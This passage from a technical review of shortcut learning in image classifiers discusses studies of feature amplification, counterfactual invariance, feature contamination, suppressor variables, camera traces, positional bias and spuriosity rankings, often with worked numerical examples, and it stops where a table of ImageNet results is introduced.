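The main experiments used 3,200 training examples and a network with eight layers of 128 units. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they could rely more on the shortcut than on the core feature even when the shortcut was less predictive. The pattern was similar for within-class correlations of 0.4 and 0.8. As expected, when amplification was equal, the networks relied more on the feature nested under fewer layers.

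Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks had a larger bias when the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core feature. They also varied the activation function, the operation a network applies between layers. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9 and the amplification ratio was 32, networks with ReLU or another nonlinear function had a larger bias than linear networks, which lack one and can compute only weighted sums. A single nonlinear layer was enough to produce a bias, while linear networks had relatively little, so amplification matters mostly in combination with nonlinearity.

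To test the same idea on images, Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours represented z_s and z_c. When both colours were equally predictive, the bias toward the circle grew as they enlarged it from 400 pixels to five times that area. At four times the area, the bias remained even when the circle was less predictive than the square. Enlarging the circle did not make its colour more predictive of the label, so its size gave no statistical reason to favour it. They suggest that this could explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

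### A theory for very wide networks

Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Training an extremely wide network is almost like using a simpler method that predicts a new input's label from its similarity to the training examples. The similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel, depends on the network's architecture. They rescaled one feature at a time and calculated how much the predictions changed.

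For a linear network with two layers, the two features had equal influence at any amplification. For a ReLU network with two layers, the difference in influence had the same sign as

α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²

The feature with the larger product of amplification and class mean has more influence. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core feature's is 0.9, the shortcut has more influence when its amplification is at least 1.24 times the core feature's.

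The proof simplifies the problem by replacing the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assuming that the examples in each class hardly vary. The second assumption weakens the conclusion considerably, because with so little variation either feature alone predicts the label almost perfectly. The class mean then acts as another scale factor, which is why α and μ appear only as a product. The theorem shows that ReLU networks respond to scale, but it is weak evidence about how they trade scale against reliability. It also gives the direction of the effect but no useful estimate of its size. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative, so a small change of scale would have almost the same effect for either feature.

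Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the assumption of little variation "somewhat risky" because real images are widely scattered. They analysed linear networks on data that form clusters of unequal size, for example many waterbirds on water and few on land. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the fully trained network gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

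w_k = π_k m_k / (v + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, m_k is the distance of its centre from the origin and v is the average variance. Without variance, the weight is 1/m_k, whatever the size of the cluster. But if v and m_k are both 1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. Linear networks can therefore favour common combinations as well, and they learn those directions faster. The finding that linear networks are unbiased holds for differences in amplification between two features, not for unequal groups.

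### Tests on photographs

Hermann and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on test images where bird and background agreed and fell on those where they disagreed. Both changes were much larger than those of their optimal classifier. They found the same pattern in celebrity portraits, where the label was "attractive" and the other feature was a smile. That example is less convincing because a smile may be part of why people called a face attractive.

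They also changed the availability of the background directly, by enlarging the bird or by removing patches of the background, turning it grey, blurring it or adding noise to it. After each change, the networks' answers more often matched the bird when the bird and background conflicted. The changes also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, of which they retrained only the last layer. In attribution maps, which score how much each part of an image contributed to an answer, the network appeared to use mainly the background at a bird size of 40% and mainly the bird at 80%.

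These changes don't isolate availability as cleanly as the coloured circles did. A larger bird shows more detail and may be easier to identify even for an ideal observer. A scene with most of its patches missing may no longer show whether it contains water, so the remaining pixels may be less predictive even though the background label is as predictive as before. An optimal classifier might therefore show some of the same shift toward the bird.

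Lim and colleagues measured predictivity and availability separately, estimating availability by how closely a feature matches the patterns that the neural tangent kernel learns fastest. In datasets that included Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits, the shortcuts were less predictive than the core features but more available. Most of these datasets are designed to make the shortcut less predictive, with it matching the label in only 95% of the images, so only its higher availability is informative. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) takes a related approach for a large vision model, assessing availability by how simply a feature can be decoded.

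### A definition that compares pairs of images

Instead of an optimal classifier, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, use pairs of images. In their definition, a feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature and for a particular model. To compare background and bird, one collects pairs that show the same kind of bird on different backgrounds, and pairs that show different kinds of bird on the same background. For each collection, one computes

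S = P(the model gives both images the same answer) − P(both images have the same label)

The background is a shortcut relative to the bird if S is lower for the pairs with different backgrounds. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two values.

A classifier that uses only the background always gives different answers when the background differs, so S is −1 for the same bird on two backgrounds. S is 1 for two kinds of bird on the same background, and the bias is 1. In the example of the thousand photographs, the classifier that used both bird and background has a bias of 0.5 if its mistakes on different images are independent.

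The classifier that used only the bird should have a bias of zero, but it doesn't. It was right 92% of the time on every background, so it gives two images of the same kind of bird the same answer with a probability of 0.92² + 0.08², or 0.85, which makes S about −0.15. For two different kinds of bird, S is about 0.15, so the bias is also 0.15. Under this definition, ordinary mistakes count as reliance on the background, and they would also count as reliance on any other feature, including the day of the week the photograph was taken.

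Li, Gai and Zhang prove that a core feature, which they define as one that matches the label exactly, can never be a shortcut. They also prove that a shortcut exists for every model whose accuracy is above 0 and below 100%, and they conclude that models almost inevitably face the risk of shortcut learning. But the second proof uses the model's own answers as the shortcut feature, so it shows only that an imperfect model makes mistakes. Such a feature need not correspond to anything a person could find in the image.

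The paper is named for its account of training, which treats each image as a player that pushes the network toward either the core feature or the shortcut. Under strong assumptions, including that each feature has its own part of the network, the network ends up relying on the shortcut when trained on all images at once, but on the core feature when trained on small random batches.

Their experiments used digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. Differences between the colours accounted for 25% of the variance in the images and differences between the two groups of digits for 17%, and the network learned colour first. This fits the results on amplification. The evidence on batch size is weaker because the test images came from the same source as the training images, so accuracy on them indicates little about reliance on colour. Test accuracy was 98.06% with batches of 128 images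 and 97.10% with all images at once.

### What counts as optimal for a photograph

Hermann and colleagues could compute an optimal classifier because they had written the rule that generated the data. Nobody knows the corresponding rule for photographs, which would give the probability of each label for every possible image. Hermann and colleagues also plot an optimal classifier for the photographs but don't specify what it takes as input.

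The same amount of reliance on the background can be too much for a sharp photograph of a bird and right for a blurred one. If a classifier could read both the bird and the background without error, the best rule would be always to follow the bird, provided that the bird predicts the correct label 99% of the time, the background does so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any influence of the background on the answer would then be excessive. But real classifiers work from pixels, and the background is useful evidence when the bird is blurred. A single measure of reliance for a whole dataset averages over both kinds of photograph.

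The baseline also depends on which classifiers it includes. A linear network that has finished training on the clustered data of Lim and colleagues already has the lowest squared error a linear classifier can reach on those data. Its preference for the larger clusters is a bias relative to a nonlinear classifier that could separate all the clusters, but not relative to the best linear fit.

Finally, a classifier may be optimal for the training data and still do badly elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which studies programs that choose the best algorithm for a given problem, defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the target beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none once the program is in use. An optimal classifier for the training data would use such a feature, so this reliance would have a shortcut bias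 of zero and still cause errors later.

The definition also has the opposite gap. If the bird alone determines the label, the background adds no predictive information even during training, so the definition would not count it as spurious. Networks use the background anyway, and shortcut bias would count this as excess reliance. The definition of spuriousness therefore covers reliance that stops being useful after training, while shortcut bias covers reliance that the training data never justified.

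One can measure a network's reliance on a feature without an optimal classifier. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares a network's accuracy on images that contain only the evidence from the object with its accuracy on images that contain only the shortcut. For shortcuts based on background or colour, ResNet-18 relied mostly on the object when the shortcut's correlation with the label was low, and mostly on the shortcut when it was high. This test can't show how much of the reliance is excessive, because an optimal classifier might also use a feature more as it becomes more predictive.

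Warranted and excess reliance can be separated when the object is clearly visible and determines the label by itself. The optimal classifier then doesn't need the background, so any reliance on it is excess. The Waterbirds dataset comes close to this case when the bird is large and sharp enough to identify. Many medical images don't, because even specialists can't always tell from a scan whether a disease is present. For these images, any estimate of shortcut bias depends on an assumption about how clearly the scan shows the disease.

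## Bias toward features that say nothing about the label

Shortcut bias is defined by comparing a network with an optimal classifier, which researchers can rarely compute for photographs. A definition based only on the model's behaviour avoids this problem. It counts a model as biased toward a feature if the model's output changes when the feature changes but the correct label does not. How often the feature occurs with each label doesn't matter, so this definition also covers features that are unrelated to the label.

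### A definition by behaviour

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, make this idea precise. Let Z be something that should not affect the answer, such as the background, and let X(z) be the image that would have resulted if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had been different. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

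A model that fails this condition is biased in the behavioural sense. A classifier that scored every bird 0.1 higher when the background was water would fail it, even in the balanced collection of 250 photographs per group, where the background is unrelated to the label.

The condition that the correct label stays the same is essential. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows this with invented restaurant reviews in which "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common. Neither the verb nor the adjective alone indicates the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it, so a model has to respond to both.

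Nobody can observe the same bird at the same moment on two backgrounds, but Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that can be tested on existing data. If the label affects the image, as a bird's species affects its appearance, an invariant model's scores must be independent of Z among images with the same label. Waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land should therefore have the same distribution of scores. Passing this test doesn't prove invariance, because water could raise the scores of some waterbirds and lower those of others without changing the distribution.

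A classifier's output can reasonably change even when the label stays the same. For example, thicker fog should make a good classifier less certain whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, because the photograph contains less evidence.

*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) points out that an "uncorrelated" feature can be independent of the label in general and still correlate with it by chance in a limited training set. If such a feature is a background measurement b with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the label y is −1 or +1, the average of y·b over 1,000 photographs will typically differ from zero by about 0.03. This is small, but an image contains thousands of such measurements, and a network can add up their chance associations. Some sensitivity to uncorrelated features may therefore come from a correlation that exists only in the training sample.

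### How a network absorbs uncorrelated features

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, describe a mechanism that doesn't need even a chance correlation. They represent each image as a sum of features:

x = Σ y·z_j·m_j (over the core features) + Σ z_j·m_j (over the background features)

The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The feature directions m_j are orthogonal unit vectors, and each feature's strength z_j is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Core features change sign with the label, unlike background features. In the test data, the core features stay the same, but the strengths of the background features lie between −1 and 0.

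The network has two layers:

h(x) = Σ a_k · ReLU(w_k · x)

Each unit k computes a weighted sum of the image and passes the sum on only if it is positive. The unit's output weight a_k is fixed at a small positive or negative value, so the unit always counts toward the same class. The loss for an image is max(1 − y·h(x), 0), which is zero once the score h(x) is at least 1 in the correct direction. Each training step also shrinks all the weights w_k slightly, and uses a batch of new images large enough to make chance associations negligible.

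If a unit is active on an image whose loss is not yet zero, the training step adds a multiple of a_k·y·x to the unit's weights. The table shows a simplified case with one core feature, one background feature and a unit that counts toward y = +1.

| Label | Core part of the image | Background part | Change in core weight | Change in background weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
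| −1 | −1 | 0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

As long as the unit is active on both images, the changes in the background weight cancel. But the core weight keeps growing, and the core part of the image labeled −1 is negative, so the unit eventually stops responding to that image. After that, only the +0.5 change remains, so the background weight grows together with the core weight. Units that count toward the other class learn the background in the same way.

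The background weight does no harm on the training data. A unit with a core weight of 1 and a background weight of 0.5 outputs 1.25 for the image labeled +1, compared with 1 from the core feature alone. The unit for the other class also outputs 1.25 for its own image. The background therefore increases the output for the class that the core feature indicates. If the background part changes to −0.5, both outputs fall to 0.75. When there are many background features, their total can push a unit's sum below zero, and the ReLU then blocks the core features' contribution too.

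Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a fixed share of the units become selective for one class and therefore learn background features. The expected loss approaches zero on data like the training data but stays substantial on the shifted data. In a linear network, which has no ReLU, every unit responds to both classes, so the background changes cancel and the problem doesn't arise.

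The theorem concerns the loss, which can be high even when the answers are right. For example, an output of 0.75 in the correct direction has a loss of 0.25. The shift is also extreme, because every background feature changes from positive to negative. The mechanism requires the background strengths to have a positive average in training. If they averaged zero, the steady growth in the table would disappear.

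In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with other activation functions, other training methods and a nonlinear relationship between the core features and the label. They also added red borders, unrelated to the label, to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of objects. Visualisations of what a deep network had learned from the bordered pictures differed clearly in colour from visualisations for the originals. This shows that the network's internal features encoded the red, but not that the red changed any of its answers.

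### A student that copies a robust teacher

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a network can become robust by copying one that already is. They used six pretrained models as teachers, including versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP is an encoder, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each student network had its teacher's architecture but started from random weights and learned to reproduce the teacher's embeddings of the training images. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each set of embeddings and tested it on eight datasets with shifted test images.

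The students did about as well as their teachers on ordinary test images but much worse on shifted ones. On the datasets based on ImageNet, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers, and they did even worse on wildlife photographs and a collection of pictures in different styles.

Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain this result because any such correlation in the teacher's embeddings should affect both networks equally. But the student learns to match the teacher only on the training images, where the background may correlate with parts of the teacher's embeddings. The student could then use the background to predict values that the teacher computed from the object. The experiment shows that copying good embeddings on a limited set of images isn't enough for robustness, but it doesn't establish that feature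 contamination is the reason.

The two networks in each pair had also learned from very different amounts of data. Zhang and colleagues conjecture, on preliminary evidence, that diverse pretraining makes the network represent uncorrelated features linearly rather than removing them, so that these features interfere less with core features.

### When an uninformative feature helps

A model may also respond to a feature unrelated to the label because doing so makes it more accurate. Suppose that waterbirds are pale, landbirds are dark, and each appears in bright light as often as in dim light. The plumage's brightness in a photograph is the bird's own shade (+1 for pale, −1 for dark) plus the lighting (+1 for bright, −1 for dim). The sky's brightness depends only on the lighting.

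| Bird | Brightness of the sky | Brightness of the plumage | Plumage minus sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waterbird | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Landbird | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Landbird | −1 | −2 | −1 |

If all four cases are equally common, the sky alone gives 50% accuracy, which is chance. The plumage alone gives at most 75%, because a brightness of 0 occurs with both kinds of bird. Subtracting the sky's brightness from the plumage's gives 100%. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses the same construction in general form. If x₁ = y + η and x₂ = η, then x₁ − x₂ is exactly y.

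Statisticians call a feature like the sky's brightness a suppressor variable because it can suppress noise in another feature. *cc-Shapley* (2026) cites work on suppressors from as early as 1941 and defines them by their causal position. Here, the bird and the lighting both affect the plumage's brightness, which makes that brightness a "collider". The sky is connected to the label only through this collider.

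A suppressor can also help when it removes only part of the noise, as in the previous section's example of scene colour and bill shape. If the colour in that example were uninformative by itself, the optimal classifier would still subtract 0.6 times its value, and accuracy would rise from 90% to 94.5%.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can use age to judge whether a reading is unusual. They suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the target could play the same role in images.

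Whether the bird classifier is biased toward lighting depends on how one changes the lighting. Suppose it computes a score by subtracting the brightness of the sky from that of the plumage, and a waterbird in dim light scores 1. If an editor brightens only the sky, the score falls to −1 and the answer changes to "landbird". If someone photographs the same bird in bright light, the sky and plumage both brighten, and the score stays at 1. The classifier relies on the sky pixels, but it is invariant to the lighting by Veitch and colleagues' definition. Haufe and colleagues note that in such cases the output is statistically independent of the suppressor, and question what it then means for a model to "use" a feature.

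A classifier can use the sky to correct for the lighting on a bird, even if the sky gives no information about the species. This correction is justified only when the sky and the bird share the same light. It would cause errors in photos taken with a flash, or when cut-out birds are pasted onto other landscapes, as in Waterbirds. A test that swaps backgrounds can therefore make a useful correction look like a bias. Changing the lighting is a better test for finding faults, unless people will use the classifier on edited pictures.

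Accuracy alone can't show whether a network uses a suppressor. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with a watermark on half the images in each class. The networks did almost equally well on test images with and without the watermark. They may have learned to subtract it from the image or to ignore it.

### Traces of the camera

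Researchers have a harder time telling whether a feature is unrelated to the label when they use a pretrained encoder, because they often can't inspect all the pretraining data. A feature that seems unrelated may have correlated with the label in that data.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders for traces of how photographs were taken and processed. They altered ImageNet images at random, for example with one of six levels of JPEG compression, and trained a linear classifier to identify the alteration from the embedding. Encoders trained on images and captions could exceed 80% accuracy for compression, sharpening and resizing, where chance is 17% or 33%. Encoders trained without labels or captions generally did worst.

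To test for camera traces, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera data. A photograph's subject can indicate the camera (bird photographers use long lenses, for example), so the researchers masked the central 95% of each photograph and used different photographers for the training and test sets. All the encoders trained with captions still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

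These results show that the embeddings contain the traces. To test whether the traces also affect answers, Ramos and colleagues classified ImageNet images by finding the most similar labelled images. Accuracy depended on whether the images with the correct label or those with other labels had the same compression as the test image, and for some encoders the difference was substantial. When compression varied at random, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all images had the same compression, so an ordinary robustness test could miss the effect.

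They also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject. All encoders did worse when the other candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One encoder's accuracy fell from almost perfect to below 85%. This is close to a direct test of the behavioural definition, since the subject stays the same while the camera changes.

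Ramos and colleagues could not establish the cause. Their follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts*, argues that it is a hidden correlation between labels and how the images were taken or processed. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The study measures such associations with Cramér's V, which is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 if one determines the other. The value for JPEG settings and labels was 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, although their training also differed in other ways.

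In a controlled experiment, the researchers recompressed the ImageNet training images with 22 different settings and varied how strongly the settings correlated with the labels. With no correlation, the compression level could be predicted from the network's embeddings only slightly better than chance. As the correlation grew, compression, resizing and the camera all became easier to predict, and compression interfered more with recognising objects. The researchers also trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images, in which the association between topic and camera data was 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396. Camera differences interfered most in the networks trained on the set with the strongest association.

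This is good evidence that a hidden correlation increases sensitivity to camera traces, but weaker evidence that the sensitivity requires one. In the version without correlation, every class contained all 22 settings, so training encouraged the network to ignore the differences between them. The researchers also trained a network on artificially generated images that all had the same JPEG setting, so the setting could not correlate with the label. Its embeddings still predicted the compression level of new images with 29.9% accuracy, compared with 17% by chance. The researchers suggest that the image generator had reproduced traces from its own training data. Alternatively, a network trained with only one setting may never learn to ignore the others.

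Sensitivity to these traces is a fault in object recognition but can help with other tasks. For example, the networks trained with strong correlations between compression and label were also better at detecting generated images.

### The centre of the image

Position is another feature that shouldn't affect which objects a model recognises. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from the CLIP family on photographs of a small object on, beside or under a piece of furniture. The models chose among four descriptions: the small object, the furniture, both together (the correct answer) and something else. The small object was usually near the centre of the photograph when it was on the furniture, and further out otherwise.

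Every model's accuracy fell when the object was off-centre, by 17.5 to 56 percentage points. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, a widely used version, fell from 65.7% to 10.5%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must have systematically scored a wrong description above the correct one.

An object under a table may also be darker or partly hidden, so Chew and colleagues pasted objects of the same size into different cells of a grid on textured backgrounds. Accuracy was still lower in the outer cells, and enlarging the objects didn't remove the difference. Position is unrelated to object type in this test, so the preference for the centre meets the behavioural definition.

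Chew and colleagues trace the problem to the way many of these models summarise an image. The model divides the image into patches and collects information from them in an extra element called the class token, which becomes the embedding. In the examples they examined, other parts of the network still responded to off-centre objects, but the class token drew mostly on the centre.

That explains where the information disappears, but not why the model learned to discard it. A likely reason is that photographers tend to centre the main subject and captions tend to name it. An object's position would then help predict whether the caption mentions the object, even though it would not help identify the object as a dog or a bottle. Chew and colleagues cite photographers' habits as one source of a similar preference in human vision, but they did not measure the correlation between position and caption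 mentions in CLIP's training data.

The preference for the centre isn't universal either. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) divided images into seven segments to test Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to long captions. The model favoured the beginning and end of the image, especially the beginning, although the central segment usually contained the most information. Longer captions mention more than the main subject, which might weaken the preference for the centre but doesn't explain why the beginning has an advantage.

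### Searching for associations nobody expected

The tests of camera traces and position started from a suspected feature. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for features that nobody has named in advance, and they don't need task labels. They start with a set of images that all fit a query, such as faces for the query "person". One model writes a caption for each image, and another extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, such as "smiling" or "black shirt". The model under test then ranks the images by how well they match the query. For each extracted feature e, the method computes

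Δ(e) = share of the top-ranked images with e − share of all images with e

Every image in the set shows a person, so smiling can't help separate people from anything else. A large Δ, the share of smiling faces among the images that best match "person" minus their share in the whole set, therefore suggests an unwarranted preference. For the model AIMv2, Δ was 12.3 percentage points. It was 18.7 points for Asian women and 16.9 for Asian men. Smiling faces were also over-represented among the best matches for "good".

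The captions contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not reverse the result. If the captions mention a smile for a share α of smiling faces and a share β of the others, the measured difference is on average (α − β) times the true one. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 12. The proof assumes that α and β are the same for the top-ranked images as for the rest. If the model under test ranks large, sharp faces higher, and smiles are easier to detect on those faces, the method could show a preference for smiling that doesn't exist.

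Parent and colleagues repeated the search on a second collection of faces. Fifteen model-and-feature pairs that stood out in the first collection also occurred in the second, and the difference was in the same direction for 14 of them. In a separate test, they used the 16 features with the largest differences to predict which images a model would rank in its top 5%. The average score was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

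They also ran the method on Waterbirds, where it extracted words such as "water" and "trees". This is a weak check because it shows that the captions mention the backgrounds, but not that a model's ranking depends on them.

The method in general has the same limitation, because it compares different images and never changes one feature while keeping the others fixed. For example, smiling people may face the camera more often, and the model might be responding to that.

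A hidden correlation could plausibly explain many of these associations, since web captions may well use words like "good" more often for pictures of smiling people. Parent and colleagues attribute such associations to the training data but did not examine them. Agreement between two collections of faces makes an association less likely to be peculiar to one of them, but it doesn't show where the model learned it.

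## Bias in individual images

Tests on large collections of images can show that a model favours smiling faces or centred objects, but not whether such a feature affected its answer for one image. That requires identifying which superficial features the image contains and which of them the model used. For example, a photograph of a duck on a lake contains water, but the model may have recognised the duck by its bill.

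### Aligned, conflicting and neutral images

Kuang and colleagues sort images by comparing their features with their labels. They call a feature biased if its bias magnitude exceeds the chosen threshold, and they pair each biased feature with the class it favours. Water in the bird photographs, for example, favours "waterbird". An image with a biased feature is bias-aligned if its label is the favoured class and bias-conflicting otherwise. An image with no biased feature is bias-neutral.

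| Group | Photographs | Threshold of 0.1 | Threshold of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 50 | Aligned | Aligned |
| Landbird on water | 50 | Conflicting | Conflicting |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | Neutral | Conflicting |
| Landbird on land | 850 | Neutral | Aligned |

At a threshold of 0.1, only water counts as biased, so the thousand photographs contain 50 aligned, 50 conflicting and 900 neutral images. At 0.01, land counts too, which gives 900 aligned images, 100 conflicting ones and no neutral ones. Earlier researchers used only the aligned and conflicting categories. Kuang and colleagues point out that these two are enough only if every image has a biased feature, as is the case in most benchmarks.

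The threshold also affects accuracy on bias-conflicting images, which researchers often report as a main result. The invented classifier that used both bird and background was right on 60% of landbirds on water and only 40% of waterbirds on land. At the higher threshold, the waterbirds on land count as neutral, so their 40% is included in the average of 95.7% for all neutral images. A neutral background can still affect the model, because "neutral" only describes how the background relates to the labels in the dataset.

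### Ranking images by their spurious cues

These categories require someone to label the background of every picture, and they don't distinguish a puddle from a lake. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues instead use a trained network to estimate how strongly each image shows the spurious cues of its class. Each unit in the network's second-to-last layer responds to some visual pattern with a number called its activation, and the network scores each class with a weighted sum of these activations.

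The researchers used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right answer even after someone slightly alters the pixels to mislead it. This makes it easier for people to see what each unit responds to. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took the five units that contributed most to the class's score on average. Five workers judged each pair of class and unit by looking at the five images that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where it responded, and altered images that exaggerated the pattern. If most workers thought the unit responded to the background or a separate object, the unit counted as spurious for that class.

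Of the 5,000 pairs, 630 were spurious, spread across 357 classes. The same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. A unit that responds to flowers, for example, is core for daisies and spurious for monarch butterflies. Some votes were close. Workers decided by three to two, for example, that a unit for the Alpine ibex responded to the mountains and not the animal. In a second check, workers confirmed that the heatmaps for 95.3% of the pairs highlighted the same thing across images with high activation.

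The spuriosity of an image x for a class c is the average standardised activation of the spurious units:

spuriosity(x, c) = (1/n) · Σ (r_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i

Here n is the number of spurious units for the class, r_i(x) is the activation of unit i, and μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation among images of the class. Suppose the otter class has two spurious units, one for water and one for rocks. If an image's water activation is two standard deviations above the otter average and its rock activation is average, the image's spuriosity is 1.

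An image with a score of zero is typical of its class but may still contain spurious cues. If nearly all otter photographs show water, a picture with plenty of water may score zero. Because the score is an average, it also doesn't show which cue is present. A picture with a lot of water and few rocks can have the same score as one with a moderate amount of both.

### Accuracy with and without the cues

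For each of the 357 classes, Moayeri and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity and the ten with the lowest. They call the difference the spurious gap. All 89 models they tested were less accurate on the low-spuriosity images, by 10 to 30 percentage points. CLIP models with no further training on ImageNet did better on the low-spuriosity images than their accuracy on the high-spuriosity images would predict, while adversarially trained networks did worse.

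This comparison, like Parent and colleagues' search for unexpected associations, uses different photographs, so an unusual pose could also contribute to the gap. The ranking also depends on one network and five units per class, and the researchers acknowledge that it misses some spurious features.

They found that the gap's variance was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. Different models also had similar gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. They conclude that a model's bias depends far more on its training data than on how it was trained. The variance comparison exaggerates this, because a model's gap averages over 3,570 images at each end and a class's gap over only ten. For a model that is right 70% of the time, chance alone would give the class gaps a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. All the models also classified the same images,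 so one unusually hard image would shift their gaps in the same direction. The CLIP models without ImageNet training support the conclusion better, because their gaps correlated least with those of the other models.

In 15.7% of the classes, the models did worse when the cue was present. The largest reported difference was for car wheels, where average accuracy was 54.2 percentage points lower on the high-spuriosity images. The spurious cue for this class is the body of a car, which is a core feature of several other classes, so a network may classify the image as a car instead of a wheel. Overall, 63.8% of the spurious features were core features of another class.

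Some of these mistakes arguably come from the labels. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-spuriosity images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-spuriosity images. For example, "sports car" is a reasonable answer for a photograph that shows a whole car but is labelled "car wheel".

The ranking method also works for models that give written answers to questions about images. *SpurLens* (2025) ranks images by how confidently an object detector finds a cue in them, then compares a model's performance on the highest- and lowest-ranked images. Across 20 object-cue pairs, these performance gaps had a correlation of 0.988 with gaps based on human judgements of whether the cue was present.

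### Retraining on images without the cues

Moayeri and colleagues also used the ranking to reduce the gap. They retrained only the classification head (the last layer, which turns activations into class scores) on the 100 lowest-spuriosity training images from each of the 357 classes. In five networks of different kinds, the spurious gap fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, while overall validation accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. The retraining took minutes on a single graphics processor.

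Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap, so the choice of images mattered. Retraining on images the network had misclassified reduced the gap only slightly and lowered accuracy considerably more. The researchers suggest that many mistakes have other causes, such as wrong labels, so these images are a poor guide to spurious cues.

The retraining stopped as soon as the gap fell below 5 percentage points, so the gap's final size mostly reflects that rule. The small loss of accuracy is more informative. A smaller gap doesn't show that a network has stopped using the cues, because the gap also shrinks if accuracy falls on the images that contain them.

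### Removing one patch at a time

Researchers can find out what a model used in a particular image by removing part of the image and seeing whether the model's answer changes. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) do this for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Their networks divide an image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A transformer can process any number of tokens, so the researchers can remove one without replacing it.

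The influence of patch k is the fall in the model's confidence in the correct class when that patch is missing:

Δ_k = confidence with all patches − confidence without patch k

They then use a bounding box, a rectangle that people have drawn around the object, to compute two token spuriosity indices:

average index = mean Δ outside the box / mean Δ inside the box

maximum index = largest Δ outside the box / largest Δ inside the box

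According to Kang and colleagues, a value above 1 indicates the model relied more on the surroundings than on the object. The table shows three invented photographs, each with ten patches. The four patches inside the box have influences of 0.10, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01.

| Photograph | Influences of the six patches outside the box | Average index | Maximum index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird with a watermark in one patch | 0.12 for one, 0 for the others | 0.4 | 1.2 |
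| Waterbird surrounded by water | 0.06 each | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Waterbird surrounded by land | −0.02 each | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The maximum index detects the watermark and the average index detects the water, but neither detects the land in the third photograph. The land lowers the model's confidence that the bird is a waterbird. Removing a patch of land raises that confidence, so the patch has a negative influence. The indices therefore miss the background in a bias-conflicting image, where it does the most harm.

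Tests that remove one patch at a time can also miss a cue that appears in many patches. If a lake fills 100 patches, removing one leaves 99 that still show water, and the classifier's confidence may hardly change. Even if a classifier used only the background, the measured influence of every patch could be close to zero.

### Results for ImageNet

Kang and colleagues applied the indices to the ImageNet validation images, leaving out 11,221 whose boxes covered almost the whole picture. They tested three networks with the same architecture but different training. One learned from labels. The other two learned without labels, DINO by matching the output of a second network and MAE by reconstructing hidden parts of images.

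The table gives the mean of the maximum index. In each cell, the first number is for the 26,317 images that all three networks classified correctly, and the second is for the 12,458 that at least one of them got wrong.

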